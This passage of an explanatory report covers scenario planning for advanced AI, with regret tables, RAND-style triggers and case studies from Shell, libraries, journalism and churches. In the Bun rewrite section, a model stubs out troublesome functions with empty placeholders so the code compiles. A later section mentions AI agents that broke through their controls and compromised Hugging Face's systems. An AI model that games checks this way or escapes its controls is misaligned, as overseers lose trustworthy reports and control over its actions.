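| Build reserves and retrain | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
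| Rebuild around AI now | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

Under the minimax regret rule, an institution chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest, which here is building reserves and retraining. The rule doesn't require probabilities, which is convenient for an event without a base rate.

Regret can hide a bad outcome because it compares each option only with the others on the list. The middle option has no regret in severe disruption, even though it scores only 4, because the other options score lower. The board should therefore also set a minimum score. If anything below 4 would mean closing schools, the middle option narrowly passes and the other two fail. The board might then look for a fourth option that scores higher in severe disruption, such as an agreement with neighbouring schools to share buildings and staff in an emergency. If it finds one, it has to recompute the regrets, since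 a new best score raises the regret of every other option in that scenario.

### What would change the answer

Planners can still use probabilities to test the result. Suppose the plateau has probability *p* and the other three scenarios share the rest equally. Carrying on beats the middle option by 1 point in the plateau and loses by 2, 4 and 3 points in the others, an average of 3. It has the higher expected score only if *p* is greater than 3(1 − *p*), which means the plateau must be more than 75% likely. Rebuilding beats the middle option by 2 points in a fast controlled takeoff and loses by 4, 1 and 1 in the others, an average of 2. If those three are equally likely, rebuilding has the higher expected score only when the fast controlled takeoff is more than 50% likely.

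These thresholds depend on the equal split. Carrying on would need only a 67% chance of a plateau if all the remaining probability went to gradual change, but an 80% chance if it all went to the fast takeoff. The equivalent range for rebuilding is wider, from 33% to 67%.

A trustee who is 90% sure that AI will stall should therefore vote to carry on. One who expects a takeoff soon should not automatically vote to rebuild, because much of that probability belongs under severe disruption, where rebuilding does worse than the middle option. Lifland and colleagues, who also expect a takeoff soon, think companies are not on track to control what they build.

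The scores deserve as much scrutiny as the probabilities. Carrying on beats the middle option only in the plateau, by one point, and that point is doubtful. The Centre for Future Generations says of its own scenarios that "there is no business-as-usual scenario", and its plateau shows why. In one ending, AI shares crash, which would hurt a pension fund. In the other, criminals use open models to attack small companies and local governments, and schools could be just as exposed. If carrying on scored 7 instead of 8 in the plateau, the middle option would be at least as good in every scenario, and no set of probabilities could justify carrying on.

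The middle option's weak point is its score of 6 in a fast controlled takeoff. The trustees should ask what use retrained teachers would be once AI can teach better than they do. Families may still want adults to look after their children, which would support a fairly high score. But if the score fell below 3, rebuilding's maximum regret would be smaller than the middle option's.

A single score can also hide a conflict. Sarma and colleagues point out that two decision makers who accept the same forecasts may choose differently because their aims, constraints and tolerance of risk differ. Good lessons, for example, do not make up for a cut to a retired teacher's pension. The charity should score the schools and the pension fund separately, and combine the results only if they agree.

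### Flexibility, adaptiveness and robustness

In their RAND report, Sarma and colleagues recommend that a strategy for advanced AI have three qualities. Flexibility is the ability to pursue different objectives as circumstances change. Adaptiveness is the ability to respond to developments nobody anticipated. Robustness is the ability to withstand shocks, a narrower meaning than in "robust option". They wrote mainly for the American government, but the distinctions carry over to the charity:

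- For flexibility, it could rent its next building on a three-year lease instead of buying it, so that it can later teach fewer children or retrain adults there.
- For adaptiveness, it could give a small committee the power to meet within a week and spend up to a fixed sum.
- For robustness, it could hold nine months of salaries in cash and keep paper copies of pupils' records.

According to the report, flexibility is especially important because timelines are short and uncertain, and even sound fixed investments may not be enough if progress speeds up. This is a reason to lease the building rather than buy it, even if buying would be cheaper over 20 years.

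Sarma and colleagues also distinguish between investments that are useful whenever transformative AI arrives and strategies that make sense only if it arrives at a particular time. Staff who understand AI are useful in all four of the charity's scenarios. Rebuilding every school is worthwhile only if a takeoff comes soon, and waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense only if change is slow. Once each option is labelled this way, the board can see which ones need a trigger.

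The kind of evidence to wait for depends on whether an institution is responding to a capability or to its effects. The charity would strengthen its computer security as soon as there is evidence that a model can break into networks, but change its vocational courses only when employers change their hiring.

### RAND's first trigger and the rewriting of Bun

RAND gives two sample triggers that should lead planners to revise the assumptions behind their longer-timeline scenarios. The first is that AI systems can complete multi-week software projects autonomously, and the second is that AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. The evidence from 2026 shows how hard it is to tell whether either trigger has been met, even though both sound concrete.

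The first can be compared with the work described in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), published in July. Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript software. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that caused Bun's crashes. He estimated that a small team would need a full year to rewrite the 535,496 lines of Zig. With an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the rewrite took 11 days in May.

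Up to 64 copies of the model worked at once. One copy wrote each piece of code, at least two others looked for errors in it, and another applied the corrections. An existing set of tests, with about a million checks, then compared the new program's behaviour with the old one's. Two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23.

This conversion easily passes RAND's trigger if judged by the amount of work, but not if judged by autonomy. Sumner spent about three hours planning it with the model, then monitored the model for most of the 11 days. Early on, the copies began overwriting one another's work, and he had to forbid the commands that caused this. Later, when he wanted the code to compile, the model replaced troublesome functions with empty placeholders until he changed its instructions.

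The project also suited AI unusually well, since the old program specified exactly what the new one should do and the tests could check it. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so he had a reason to publicise a success. The result is still real, but two trustees could read his account and disagree about whether the trigger had fired. They could even disagree about whether "multi-week" refers to the time a person would need or the time the AI spends working.

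### RAND's second trigger and the share of research

Whether the second trigger has fired depends on what "AI research" includes. It would have fired if research meant writing code. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, and that engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025.

Code is a poor stand-in for research, though, and its quantity is a poor measure of output. According to The Decoder, Anthropic called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". The median estimate in a March 2026 survey of 130 employees was that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model raised output fourfold, and the company thought even that was a little high.

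In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* provided a better measure, which is how much of the company's AI research and development AI performs. It also tracks how well people oversee AI agents and how the company allocates computing power. Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Claude led about a quarter of this work, so the trigger has not fired by that measure.

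Even the 26% figure doesn't quite match RAND's trigger. AI may do most of the work on a task that a person leads, so the share that is "substantially automated" could be well above 26%. The figure also comes from one company, while RAND's trigger covers AI research in general. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and may almost fully automate it by the end of that year. An institution using this trigger should therefore settle its wording in the next few months.

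### A named source, a threshold and an owner

A usable trigger specifies where the evidence will come from, what value counts, and who has to check it.

The **source** should have little to gain from the result. Sarma and colleagues note that OpenAI funded a mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's performance. Sources also become outdated, since leading benchmarks often stop distinguishing between models within two years. METR is an obvious independent source on AI's research abilities, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), a report for METR, that these abilities are getting harder to measure. Each trigger therefore needs a backup source and a date for reviewing the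 original one.

A trigger's threshold needs a margin for error. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of Anthropic's report put the central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Nobody can measure research speed precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2.03, so a trigger set at exactly two would depend on rounding. It would be better to act when two falls within the range of credible estimates. METR's later estimate of about two would easily meet that test.

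Borrowing a company's threshold is risky because the company can change it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes to its safety policy since the previous report. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects companies to modify or ignore a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, but also to act on a plainly dangerous model that has not technically crossed one. Either response may be sensible for the company, but a charity that waits for a company to declare a threshold crossed lets that company decide when the charity acts. The charity should copy the definition it wants into its own plan, with the date.

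The **owner** is a named person who checks the source on fixed days and can call a meeting. Without one, each trustee may assume another is checking. The owner should not be someone whose project would suffer if the trigger fired. For instance, the director in charge of a new school building is the wrong person to watch for evidence that the charity won't need it.

The charity's triggers might look like this, again with invented thresholds:

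| Event | Source and substitute | Threshold | Owner | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over AI research | Anthropic's measure; METR's assessments | AI leads at least 40% of the work | Deputy director | Board meets within a week and suspends new commitments longer than three years |
| School leavers cannot find work | The charity's own survey; national job figures | Share in work or training after six months falls 10 points below its three-year average | Head of careers | Staff revise courses for the next intake |
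| AI shares crash | Fund manager's monthly valuation; a published share index | The fund's AI holdings lose 30% in a quarter | Chair of the pension trustees | Trustees review the fund's investments that week |
| No takeoff develops | The sources in the first row | AI leads less than 40% of the work in December 2029 | Finance director | Board decides whether to spend part of the reserve on teaching |

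Requiring two of three sources to agree can reduce both false alarms and missed changes. Suppose each source has a 10% chance of a false alarm in a given year and an 80% chance of detecting a real change. If their errors are independent, the two-of-three rule cuts false alarms to about 3% (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³) and raises detection to about 90% (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.8³). The gain shrinks if the sources rely on the same data, and much of the public evidence on AI research relies on data from Anthropic.

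### Automatic action or a meeting

Sarma and colleagues recommend explicit triggers but warn against treating indicators as "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional examinations, exhausted benchmarks that were meant to last for years and spread rapidly among consumers, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. The report says this is partly because thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people disputed what each milestone meant, and responses depended on circumstances nobody could foresee.

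The same history can also support making responses automatic, because officials who can explain away every milestone as it passes may never respond if the choice is left to them. The charity can meet both concerns by making the meeting automatic and leaving large decisions to the people in it. If they decide to do nothing, they should write down why and what evidence would change their minds. Cheap, reversible steps, such as suspending new long leases, can also be automatic.

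### When a trigger fires too late

A trigger helps only if the institution can finish its response before it needs the result. Suppose the source publishes every quarter, the board meets every quarter and retraining the teachers takes a year. In the worst case, the charity waits three months for the figure and three more for the meeting, so it finishes the retraining 18 months after the event. Monthly figures and a board that can meet within a week would shorten this only to about 13 months, because most of the delay is the training.

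In Todd's extrapolation, Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027. Teachers who started retraining then would finish in mid-2028, some months after the date he gives for nearly fully automated research. The charity should therefore start retraining now and reserve triggers for quick actions, such as moving cash or suspending a building contract.

Sarma and colleagues make a similar point about governments. They consider annual assessments too slow if transformative abilities emerge in the late 2020s, and they want monitoring that can detect sudden jumps as well as extend trends. They think labour policy can respond to measured job losses, but that the means of responding, including places on retraining courses, take years to create. They accept that many of the preparations they recommend may not be ready in time if the shortest credible timelines prove correct.

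A takeoff that one company keeps secret might not set off any of the triggers in time. In that case, only the charity's earlier preparations will help, which is another reason to hold reserves.

### Planning only for comfortable futures

Boards can also avoid difficult choices by leaving out the scenarios that would force them. In the charity's table, removing the fast takeoff and severe disruption cuts the largest regret of carrying on from 6 to 2, and that of the middle option from 2 to 1. The middle option is still better, but by one point instead of four, and a board short of money could easily decide that one point was not worth the expense.

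Sarma and colleagues warn against basing plans on comfortable futures that merely seem probable. In their experience, planning for harder scenarios often produces tools that also work in easier ones. The charity's cash reserve is one such tool, since it would also help after a fire or a fall in enrolment. A plan to run every school without the internet for a year would be much less useful in a plateau, so the board should check whether each measure would help in easier scenarios before counting on that benefit.

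### Preparing for something that does not come

Those who favour early preparation argue that it would do less harm than being caught unprepared. Sarma and colleagues set out both sides. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody is ready, the harm could be severe, whereas if it arrives in 2050, much of the early spending will still have produced useful skills and institutions. But money spent on speculative dangers can't be spent on present needs, and this loss is easy to overlook because the work it would have funded never happens. Taken to its extreme, the argument for early preparation would justify almost any precaution, since someone can always point to a possible catastrophe.

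For the charity, the regret of 5 for rebuilding in a plateau reflects the harm of over-preparing. Pupils would have lost experienced teachers, and the charity would have paid for systems that never became good enough. Converting one of the ten schools first would reduce the regret to 0.5, if the harm is proportional to the number of schools. The charity would give up most of the benefit in a fast takeoff, but it would learn how to convert the other nine and could do so sooner if the trigger fired.

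Temporary measures also need an end date, because people whose jobs depend on a programme will seldom propose closing it. The last row of the trigger table serves this purpose, but it leaves the decision to the board because three quiet years would not prove that AI had stalled for good.

### Reports that nobody acts on

An institution can develop scenarios and still fail to act on them, as most of Shell did at first after its planners' 1972 warning. Sarma and colleagues find that decision makers have historically underused forecasts, partly because few forecasts address the choices they face. They add that ad hoc efforts rarely lead organisations to plan around forecasts, and that senior leaders will probably have to direct the work.

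The table of options deals with the first problem, since every row is something the charity can do. The board can handle the second through its routine work, by approving the cost of retraining in the annual budget, putting the dates for checking each trigger in its calendar, and asking every owner for a short report even when nothing has happened. New trustees and staff also need a briefing, because a trigger lapses if its owner leaves and nobody takes over. If the board praises the scenarios but funds none of this, it has chosen to carry on as before, and the secretary should record that as its decision.

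## How companies, professional bodies and charities use AI scenarios

Business leaders can plan with ready-made AI scenarios, such as those in *Four Scenarios for AI in 2030* (Snyder, 2026). The Wharton School, an American business school where Snyder is a senior fellow, published the piece in November as an opinion article. It begins with recent events that pointed in different directions, including AI agents that broke through their controls and compromised the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. A single writer can respond to news that quickly, but Snyder writes for business leaders in general, and the article isn't based on any particular firm's decision. Institutions that have used scenarios for their own planning provide better evidence of how scenarios are used.

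### Shell's AI scenario

Shell added AI to its scenario planning half a century after its oil scenarios. *The 2025 Energy Security Scenarios* (2025) describes three futures up to 2100. In *Surge*, AI raises productivity and starts a new wave of growth. In *Archipelagos*, worries about trade, borders and resources hold technology back. *Horizon* is a normative scenario that assumes the world reaches net-zero emissions by 2050 and describes how it could do so.

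In *The 2025 Energy Security Scenarios*, a set of Shell slides, Wood (2025) calculates GDP as output per worker times the number of workers, with AI raising the first and reducing the second. If AI raised output per worker by 20% and displaced 5% of workers, for example, GDP would be 14% higher (1.20 × 0.95 = 1.14). Nieboer's *Surge of Optimism in Shell's Scenario* reports that the world economy in *Surge* is about 15% larger by 2060 than in Shell's other two scenarios.

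Shell's scenario writers describe the consequences for energy in detail. In *Surge*, factories build small nuclear reactors on assembly lines, the first ships powered by them enter service just before 2050, and every ocean-going vessel is nuclear by late in the century (Shell, 2025). Yet neither the slides nor Shell's summaries mention superintelligence. The omission is strange because the scenario runs to 2100, and most experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey thought AGI likely by then. It also fits badly with Shell's stated aim of making managers consider "even events that may only be remotely possible". The formula suits AI that helps workers, but it explains little about an economy in which machines do nearly all the work.

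Very fast growth driven by AI would matter to Shell, even though the company's subject is energy and its own plans are short. *The 2026 Energy Security Scenarios* (2026) gives Shell's operating plan as three years and its outlook as ten. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Anthropic Institute, includes an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP grows by 15% a year, fast enough to double the economy in five years. Shell estimates that new energy technologies have historically taken 15 to 25 years to establish themselves and as long again to spread through the whole energy system. Either power would run short or growth would slow, and both would affect Shell within its ten-year outlook.

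Outside checks have covered the warming implied by Shell's scenarios. Sokolov, Paltsev and colleagues (2023), in *Temperature Implications of the 2023 Shell Energy Security Scenarios*, modelled how much warming an earlier set would cause. The team was based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and included co-authors from Shell. Its study predates *Surge*, so it does not cover the AI assumptions. In the 2026 edition, Shell kept *Surge* and rewrote *Archipelagos*, whose projected warming in 2100 rose from 2.2°C to 2.5°C.

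Shell calls its scenarios one of many variables in its strategy, so outsiders cannot tell whether *Surge* changed any decision. Shell concludes that oil and gas need continued investment in all three scenarios because existing fields run down two to three times as fast as demand might fall. That conclusion also suits Shell's business, so an institution that borrows the scenarios should compare it with work from outside the oil and gas industry.

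### Research libraries

The Association of Research Libraries (2024) and a partner body, the Coalition for Networked Information, wrote four scenarios for 2035 to help research libraries plan. Digital Science, a company that sells software to researchers, sponsored the background research. A joint task force drew on interviews, focus groups and workshops, then chose two axes: whether developers design AI with society's needs in mind, and how far society adopts AI and adapts to it. The results were:

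- *Democratized and Socially Integrated AI*: people and AI work together safely, and knowledge becomes more open.
- *Consumer-Oriented AI*: most progress goes into entertainment and other consumer products, and research changes little.
- *Laissez-Faire AI*: hasty use of biased or faulty systems destroys trust and leads to poor regulation.
- *Autonomous AI*: AI becomes an increasingly independent partner in research, knowledge advances faster than people could manage alone, and society gives up more and more control, partly without noticing.

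The *Autonomous AI* scenario comes closest to superintelligence, at least in research. But it still presents AI as a "partner and collaborator" and does not address whether a university would still need a library.

*Strategic Implications of AI Futures for Research Libraries* (Estlund and Hudson Vitale, 2026) describes a two-day workshop in Washington in December 2024 where library leaders tested their plans against the scenario set. Beforehand, participants wrote down what was changing, what early signs they had seen and which decisions they would soon have to make. They then worked in groups, each developing strategies for one scenario. Participants rated all the strategies for impact and effort, and each group ranked them for its own scenario. Strategies that ranked high in several scenarios counted as robust. These included training staff in AI, writing more flexible job descriptions,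 and working with AI researchers on campus.

The impact ratings did little to separate good ideas from weak ones, since most strategies scored above 3.5 out of 5 and none scored below 2. The effort ratings were more informative. The strategies with the greatest impact generally needed the most effort, but a few were expected to have a large impact for little effort, such as using AI to make digitised archives easier to use. The published action tables set deadlines, such as "1–3 months", but didn't name events that would make a library change its plans.

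The association's scenarios received a follow-up review, which most scenario projects lack. Early in 2026, Estlund and Hudson Vitale concluded that the two axes were still the best way to distinguish the possible futures. They found that libraries had made the most consistent progress on staff training and had done less to control AI agents that act across several computer systems, for example by recording what the agents do. Both had contributed to the scenarios and attended the workshop, so their approval of the axes is a self-assessment, while their list of unfinished work is more convincing because it is less flattering.

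### One university's half-day

The University of Delaware's library, which also runs museums and a press, used the four scenarios at a half-day retreat in February 2025. Hudson Vitale and Johnson report in *Anticipating Tomorrow* that its senior leaders split into four groups, one for each scenario. The groups listed opportunities and risks, turned them into possible actions, and looked for those that would help in several scenarios. They finished with ten priorities and three main actions: train staff in AI, work with other groups on campus, and keep a welcoming place where people can meet in person.

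It is hard to tell how much the scenarios contributed. The library had been testing a chatbot for simple enquiries since 2024, and it might well have trained its staff and joined campus projects anyway. Hudson Vitale and Johnson don't mention any plan that the leaders dropped because of the retreat, which would have been stronger evidence that the scenarios mattered. The most interesting decision was to keep investing in the building, because a meeting about AI could easily have led the library to shift money from rooms to software. Participants decided that people would still want the human side of a library even if AI became dominant.

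The *Autonomous AI* group described a future in which the library supervises automated decisions. In this scenario, AI also advances knowledge beyond what people could achieve, but the published account doesn't explain how librarians would check such a system's work. An institution using these scenarios should have its own group answer that question.

### A foundation and the future of journalism

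*AI in Journalism Futures* (Caswell and Fang, 2024) describes how the Open Society Foundations, a philanthropic network, developed scenarios to guide its own and other funders' investments in AI and news. The foundation held an open competition for 300-word scenarios about the next 5 to 15 years and received 880 usable entries from about 70 countries. Judges who didn't know the writers' names chose 40 of them, and the organisers invited others. Participants expanded 45 entries into longer scenarios, from which the organisers extracted 102 drivers. In April 2024, 60 people met in Italy for two days and turned this material into five scenarios.

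In *Machines in the Middle*, AI gathers and produces most news without journalists. In *Power Flows to Those Who Know Your Needs*, power goes to whoever best understands what each person wants to know. In *Omniscience for Me, Noise for You*, society divides into people AI informs well and people it overwhelms or exploits. In *AI on a Leash*, governments or the public restrict AI's use.

The fifth scenario, *AI with Its Own Agency and Power*, was added late, after the organisers asked what the group was missing. In it, people gradually hand over so much to AI that they no longer control how information flows. Caswell and Fang say this is not a takeover by superintelligent machines. Most participants still took the discussion seriously, and many said that progress since ChatGPT had made them reconsider how plausible superintelligence was.

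A professional scenario planner helped run the workshop. Over the following weeks, the organisers asked for criticism, speaking with about 25 participants and receiving written comments from another ten. The main complaint was that too many participants held established positions in the news business. One compared the exercise to asking a fifteenth-century scribe what printing would do. The organisers agreed that they had needed more technologists and younger people, and said they had tried without much success to recruit from technology companies. Their report came out four months after the workshop, too soon to show whether the scenarios influenced any grant.

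### Why extreme futures are missing

The table compares the cases.

| Case | Commissioned by | Horizon | Superintelligence | Check | Decision that followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell's *Surge* | Shell | 2100 | Absent from its summaries | Outside study of an earlier set's warming | None that outsiders can trace |
| Research libraries | Two associations | 2035 | Approached in one scenario of four | Workshop, and a review a year later | Shared list of strategies |
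| University of Delaware | Library's senior leaders | 2035 | As above | Group discussion | Training, campus projects, investment in the building |
| *AI in Journalism Futures* | Open Society Foundations | 5 to 15 years | Takeover ruled out in the nearest scenario of five | Participants' criticism | Further projects planned |

None of the 12 scenarios in the three published sets is about superintelligence, though two come close. Three sets are too few to show how common such scenarios are among institutions in general. Mollick (2025) writes in *Confronting Impossible Futures* that, in conversations with people in industry, universities and government, he found very few organisations seriously planning even for AI to keep improving, although many plan a decade ahead.

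Entrepreneurs' Organization's *Embrace the AI Tipping Point*, written for a membership body of business founders, does include superintelligence. It uses a grid for 2030 with one axis running from narrow AI to AGI or superintelligence and the other showing how widely people use AI. Putting AGI and superintelligence at the same end hides a large difference between them, but members still have to think about very capable AI.

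The best reason to leave out extreme futures is that an ordinary institution can do little about them. A library cannot slow down an AI company or negotiate with China, and a day spent discussing human extinction leaves less time to plan next year's budget. BCG's *Beyond Tomorrow*, a consultancy's set of scenarios for 2050, calls shocks "outliers for strategic planning" and advises leaders to focus on what is probable. But calling superintelligence an outlier is itself a forecast, which Lifland and colleagues would dispute.

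People may also be reluctant to raise extreme possibilities in front of colleagues. After the journalism workshop, many participants said that their small groups had discussed bolder ideas than they presented to the whole room. If that happens elsewhere, published scenarios will be less extreme than their authors' real views.

The argument for including these futures is that they could do the most damage to the institution and the people it serves, and an institution can prepare for events it can't prevent. For example, a library that lets an AI company train on its archives can't take the material back out of the model. If the company later became far more powerful than any university, the library couldn't enforce better terms, so it should insist on stricter terms before it signs. The libraries' workshop recommended identifying collections that nobody should use to train AI, but its reasons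 were cultural and contractual.

Leaving out a possible future also weakens any claim that a strategy is robust. The libraries' training plan isn't fully operational until its second year. The plan works in four scenarios where librarians still have jobs in the third year, but nobody tested it in a scenario where they don't.

An extreme scenario is worth including if it would change a decision the institution is about to make. A group can test this in an hour by writing one page about a fast takeoff, stopping at the point where the institution could no longer act, and checking its pending contracts, buildings and hires against that page. If a library, for example, would shorten a ten-year contract or copy its most fragile records sooner, the scenario belongs in the set.

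### Rewriting a borrowed set

A small institution without a foresight team can start from somebody else's scenarios, as Delaware did. Libraries can run the exercise themselves with a toolkit from the Association of Research Libraries (2025). For other employers, the World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* combines AI progress with the supply of skilled workers up to 2030 and is aimed at corporate strategists. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) is a British set written for policymakers.

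Borrowing existing scenarios saves months of writing, but the borrower also takes on the purpose they were written for. The Centre for Future Generations chose its drivers by asking whether they could alter decisions such as redirecting billions in investment or reshaping international agreements. Few charities make such decisions. The Centre set its thresholds for the same purpose. It counts safeguards against misuse as sufficient unless AI-assisted attacks cause more than a million deaths, do more than $100 billion of damage or shift an election result by more than 3%. A fraud that ruined a charity and all its clients would not meet any of these thresholds.

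Suppose a charity that gives debt advice has 12 employees and must decide whether to renew its office lease for five years. It could rewrite parts of the Centre's set like this, with invented thresholds:

| In the borrowed set | In the charity's version |
|---|---|
| Large-scale misuse, measured in deaths, damage and election results | AI-assisted fraudsters cheat 50 clients in a year, or an attack closes the case files for a week |
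| Job losses, left out as a consequence of other drivers | Restored: local unemployment rises enough to double the number of callers |
| Number of people using AI, left out for the same reason | Restored: half of callers have already asked a chatbot for advice |
| US–China rivalry, measured by projects above $10 billion | Dropped, unless it changes a price or law the charity depends on |
| Nothing about charities' income | Added: the main funder will pay only for advice given with AI |

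The two restored drivers probably matter most to the charity, because they are effects it has to deal with and it can't influence their causes. The Centre had good reason to leave them out, since a government would rather act on causes.

Borrowed scenarios can also be out of date or written for somewhere else. The Government Office for Science developed its first AI scenarios in 2023 but did not publish them until April 2025, so they were already about two years old when other organisations could first borrow them. The Association of Research Libraries says that its scenarios take a North American perspective, and a library in Kenya would need different assumptions about funding, languages and access to computing. A borrower should also check whether the set leaves out important futures, such as a takeoff.

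### Sharing the work

Similar organisations can share the cost of a set of scenarios and of learning to use it. The Association of Research Libraries' *Futurescape Libraries*, a grant application, requested $149,885 to spend a year introducing the existing scenarios to the profession. Few small libraries could pay that alone, but split among 50 it would be about $3,000 each. Sharing also lets members compare their experiences a year later. But people in one profession tend to have the same blind spots, as the journalists found, so a group of advice charities should invite a software developer, a funder and some clients. Each charity should still score the options itself, because a strategy that suits a large city branch may bankrupt a village one.

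AI can produce a first draft of scenarios more cheaply. *A Human-written Preface* (Caswell, 2025) describes how the journalism project was repeated in 2025 with 1,000 invented personalities in place of the human contributors. The Tinius Trust, a Norwegian media owner, paid for it. People wrote 12 prompts and submitted them in order, and an OpenAI agent did the rest, including writing the report. Caswell published the first result unchanged and warned that it contained errors and invented facts. The experiment showed that a small body could complete every step of a large exercise without a large staff, but not that the resulting scenarios were as good as those from human contributors. A charity that delegated the whole exercise would also miss the arguments among its own people.

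### A one-day session

The debt-advice charity could run its own session with 8 to 12 people. The plan below combines steps from the library exercises with a scenario those exercises lacked.

1. **The week before.** Everyone reads the borrowed scenarios and privately writes down the decisions due in the next three years and the most extreme future they take seriously. The organiser collects the answers without names, so that nobody has to be the first to mention superintelligence.
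2. **Rewriting (90 minutes).** The group strikes out assumptions that don't fit the charity, restores missing drivers and agrees on three ordinary scenarios and one fast takeoff.
3. **Working in one future (90 minutes).** Each pair or trio takes one scenario and decides what would happen to clients, staff and income, and what the charity would wish it had done in 2027.
4. **Testing the options (two hours).** The whole group scores every option in all four scenarios. It then rates the best ones for effort, because a charity with 12 employees can't carry out ten priorities at once.
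5. **Deciding (one hour).** The group picks no more than three actions and gives each a named person, a date and a sum of money. It also names one thing the charity will stop doing to make room for them.

If the director has no authority to sign the lease, at least two trustees should attend. The group should set a date to meet again a year later to check which actions people carried out and whether the scenarios still make sense.

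## How religious bodies have used scenarios and could use them

Religious bodies run schools, hospitals and pension funds, so they face many of the same decisions as other charities. They also teach what a person is and what people may hope for, and advanced AI could raise new questions about both. American Protestants imagined the future of their churches in three recent exercises, but none included a scenario built around superintelligence. The Catholic Church has published moral teaching on AI, which can help planners judge a future but does not specify which futures to consider.

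### A council meeting in 2035

Faithful Futures is an annual conference on AI run by the Episcopal Church, the Evangelical Lutheran Church in America, the Presbyterian Church (U.S.A.) and the United Methodist Church. About 60 people attended the second one, in Minneapolis in September 2025, and another 300 signed up to watch online, according to *Faith leaders bring ethical concerns, curiosity to AI debate at multi-denominational conference* (Paulsen, 2025). Participants represented 16 Christian traditions and three faiths, according to AI and Faith's *Faithful Futures Summit 2025*.

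One session was a simulation led by Jane McGonigal, a game designer at the Institute for the Future, a Californian research group. *Game on* (Ferguson, 2025) describes how she began with three short warm-up exercises about the environment. One asked whether people would support dimming the sun to stop global warming if it might cause a ten-year winter. She then invited them to join a "Council of Ethical Imagination" that meets in 2035 to consider seven questions.

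| Scenario | Situation in 2035 | Question for the council |
|---|---|---|
| AI Companions | Many people feel emotional and spiritual bonds with AI carers | Can these relationships preserve human dignity? |
| AI Misinformation | Nobody can tell fake sermons and religious videos from real ones | How do Christians learn to judge what is true? |
| The Jobless Generation | Automation has left many young people without work or purpose | What is the church for when work no longer gives people worth? |
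| Planetary Stewardship AI | Governments and companies are designing an AI to manage the environment | What should theology contribute to the design? |
| The Church and the AI Rights Movement | The public is arguing over legal or moral personhood for advanced AI | What does faith teach about the soul and artificial beings? |
| Digital Sabbath | People use AI to optimise everything, including prayer | Can the church offer a different way to rest? |
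| The Sanctuary Network | Christians have set up neighbourhoods free of AI surveillance | Is this a rejection of progress or a stand for dignity? |

Small groups each chose a question and discussed it for about 45 minutes. McGonigal suggested five ways a church could respond: speaking out, guiding its members, changing its own practices and rituals, creating new services or institutions, and organising for social change. She told the groups they would succeed if they thought of at least one thing that had never occurred to them.

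That was a reasonable goal for 45 minutes, but it is a long way from planning. The exercise doesn't explain how the seven situations arose, and all seven could occur together in 2035. A church therefore can't use them to test whether a plan that works in one future would fail in another. It could do so by writing several versions of one situation. For *The Jobless Generation*, the jobs could disappear over 15 years in one version, over two years in another, and not at all in a third.

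Several of the situations are also flattering to the church. The designers of the planetary AI invite religious groups to advise them, and the council exists because the church has a say in powerful technologies. McGonigal quoted the futurist Jim Dator's rule that any useful statement about the future should at first seem ridiculous. A future in which nobody asks the church's opinion might have been a harder test for this audience.

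Participants did discuss more extreme AI in a separate session the day before the simulation. Lorenzo Lebrija, an Episcopal priest who runs a seminary's research institute, led a discussion of AGI, which he defined as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. In his worst case, such systems break down society so quickly that humanity ends, and he asked whether the church should speak out against developing them. Some people answered that AI could also bring great advances in medicine, and others thought companies were exaggerating its powers. Nicholas Knisely, the bishop of Rhode Island and a member of his church's AI task force, said he was not particularly worried about a catastrophe "in our lifetime".

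Knisely's view is a forecast, and participants in the simulation had no chance to explore a future in which it proved wrong. The organisers could have added Lebrija's worst case as an eighth situation, ending it at the last point where a church could still act.

Ferguson does not report that anyone checked the seven situations or made a decision after the groups shared their ideas. The organisers later published the simulation in an 86-page journal, so other churches can reuse it. Its influence on the four denominations would be hard to prove because they were already working on AI policy. The Lutherans and Presbyterians had instructions from their national assemblies, and the Episcopal task force, formed after two resolutions in 2024, will report in 2027. A recommendation that somebody could trace to an idea from Minneapolis would be better evidence of influence.

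### One future for the Diocese of Texas

The Institute for the Future also wrote a report for the Episcopal Diocese of Texas. *Provocations* (Johansen, Maguire and colleagues, 2024) describes an imagined 2035 in five areas: faith, climate, health, learning and philanthropy. Its "futureback" method starts in an imagined future and works back to present choices. Each chapter contains a dispatch from 2035 and the present-day "drivers" and "signals" behind it.

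The institute uses "driver" in its own way, to mean a large, established trend such as falling church membership. Gabe Cervantes, who works there, explained the term on the Try Tank Podcast in 2025 and distinguished drivers from signals, which are small changes that have not yet spread and could disrupt those trends. Lebrija, who hosts the podcast, gave an example of a signal: a report that more young Europeans were going to church. A driver in this sense is nearly fixed, much like Wack's predetermined elements.

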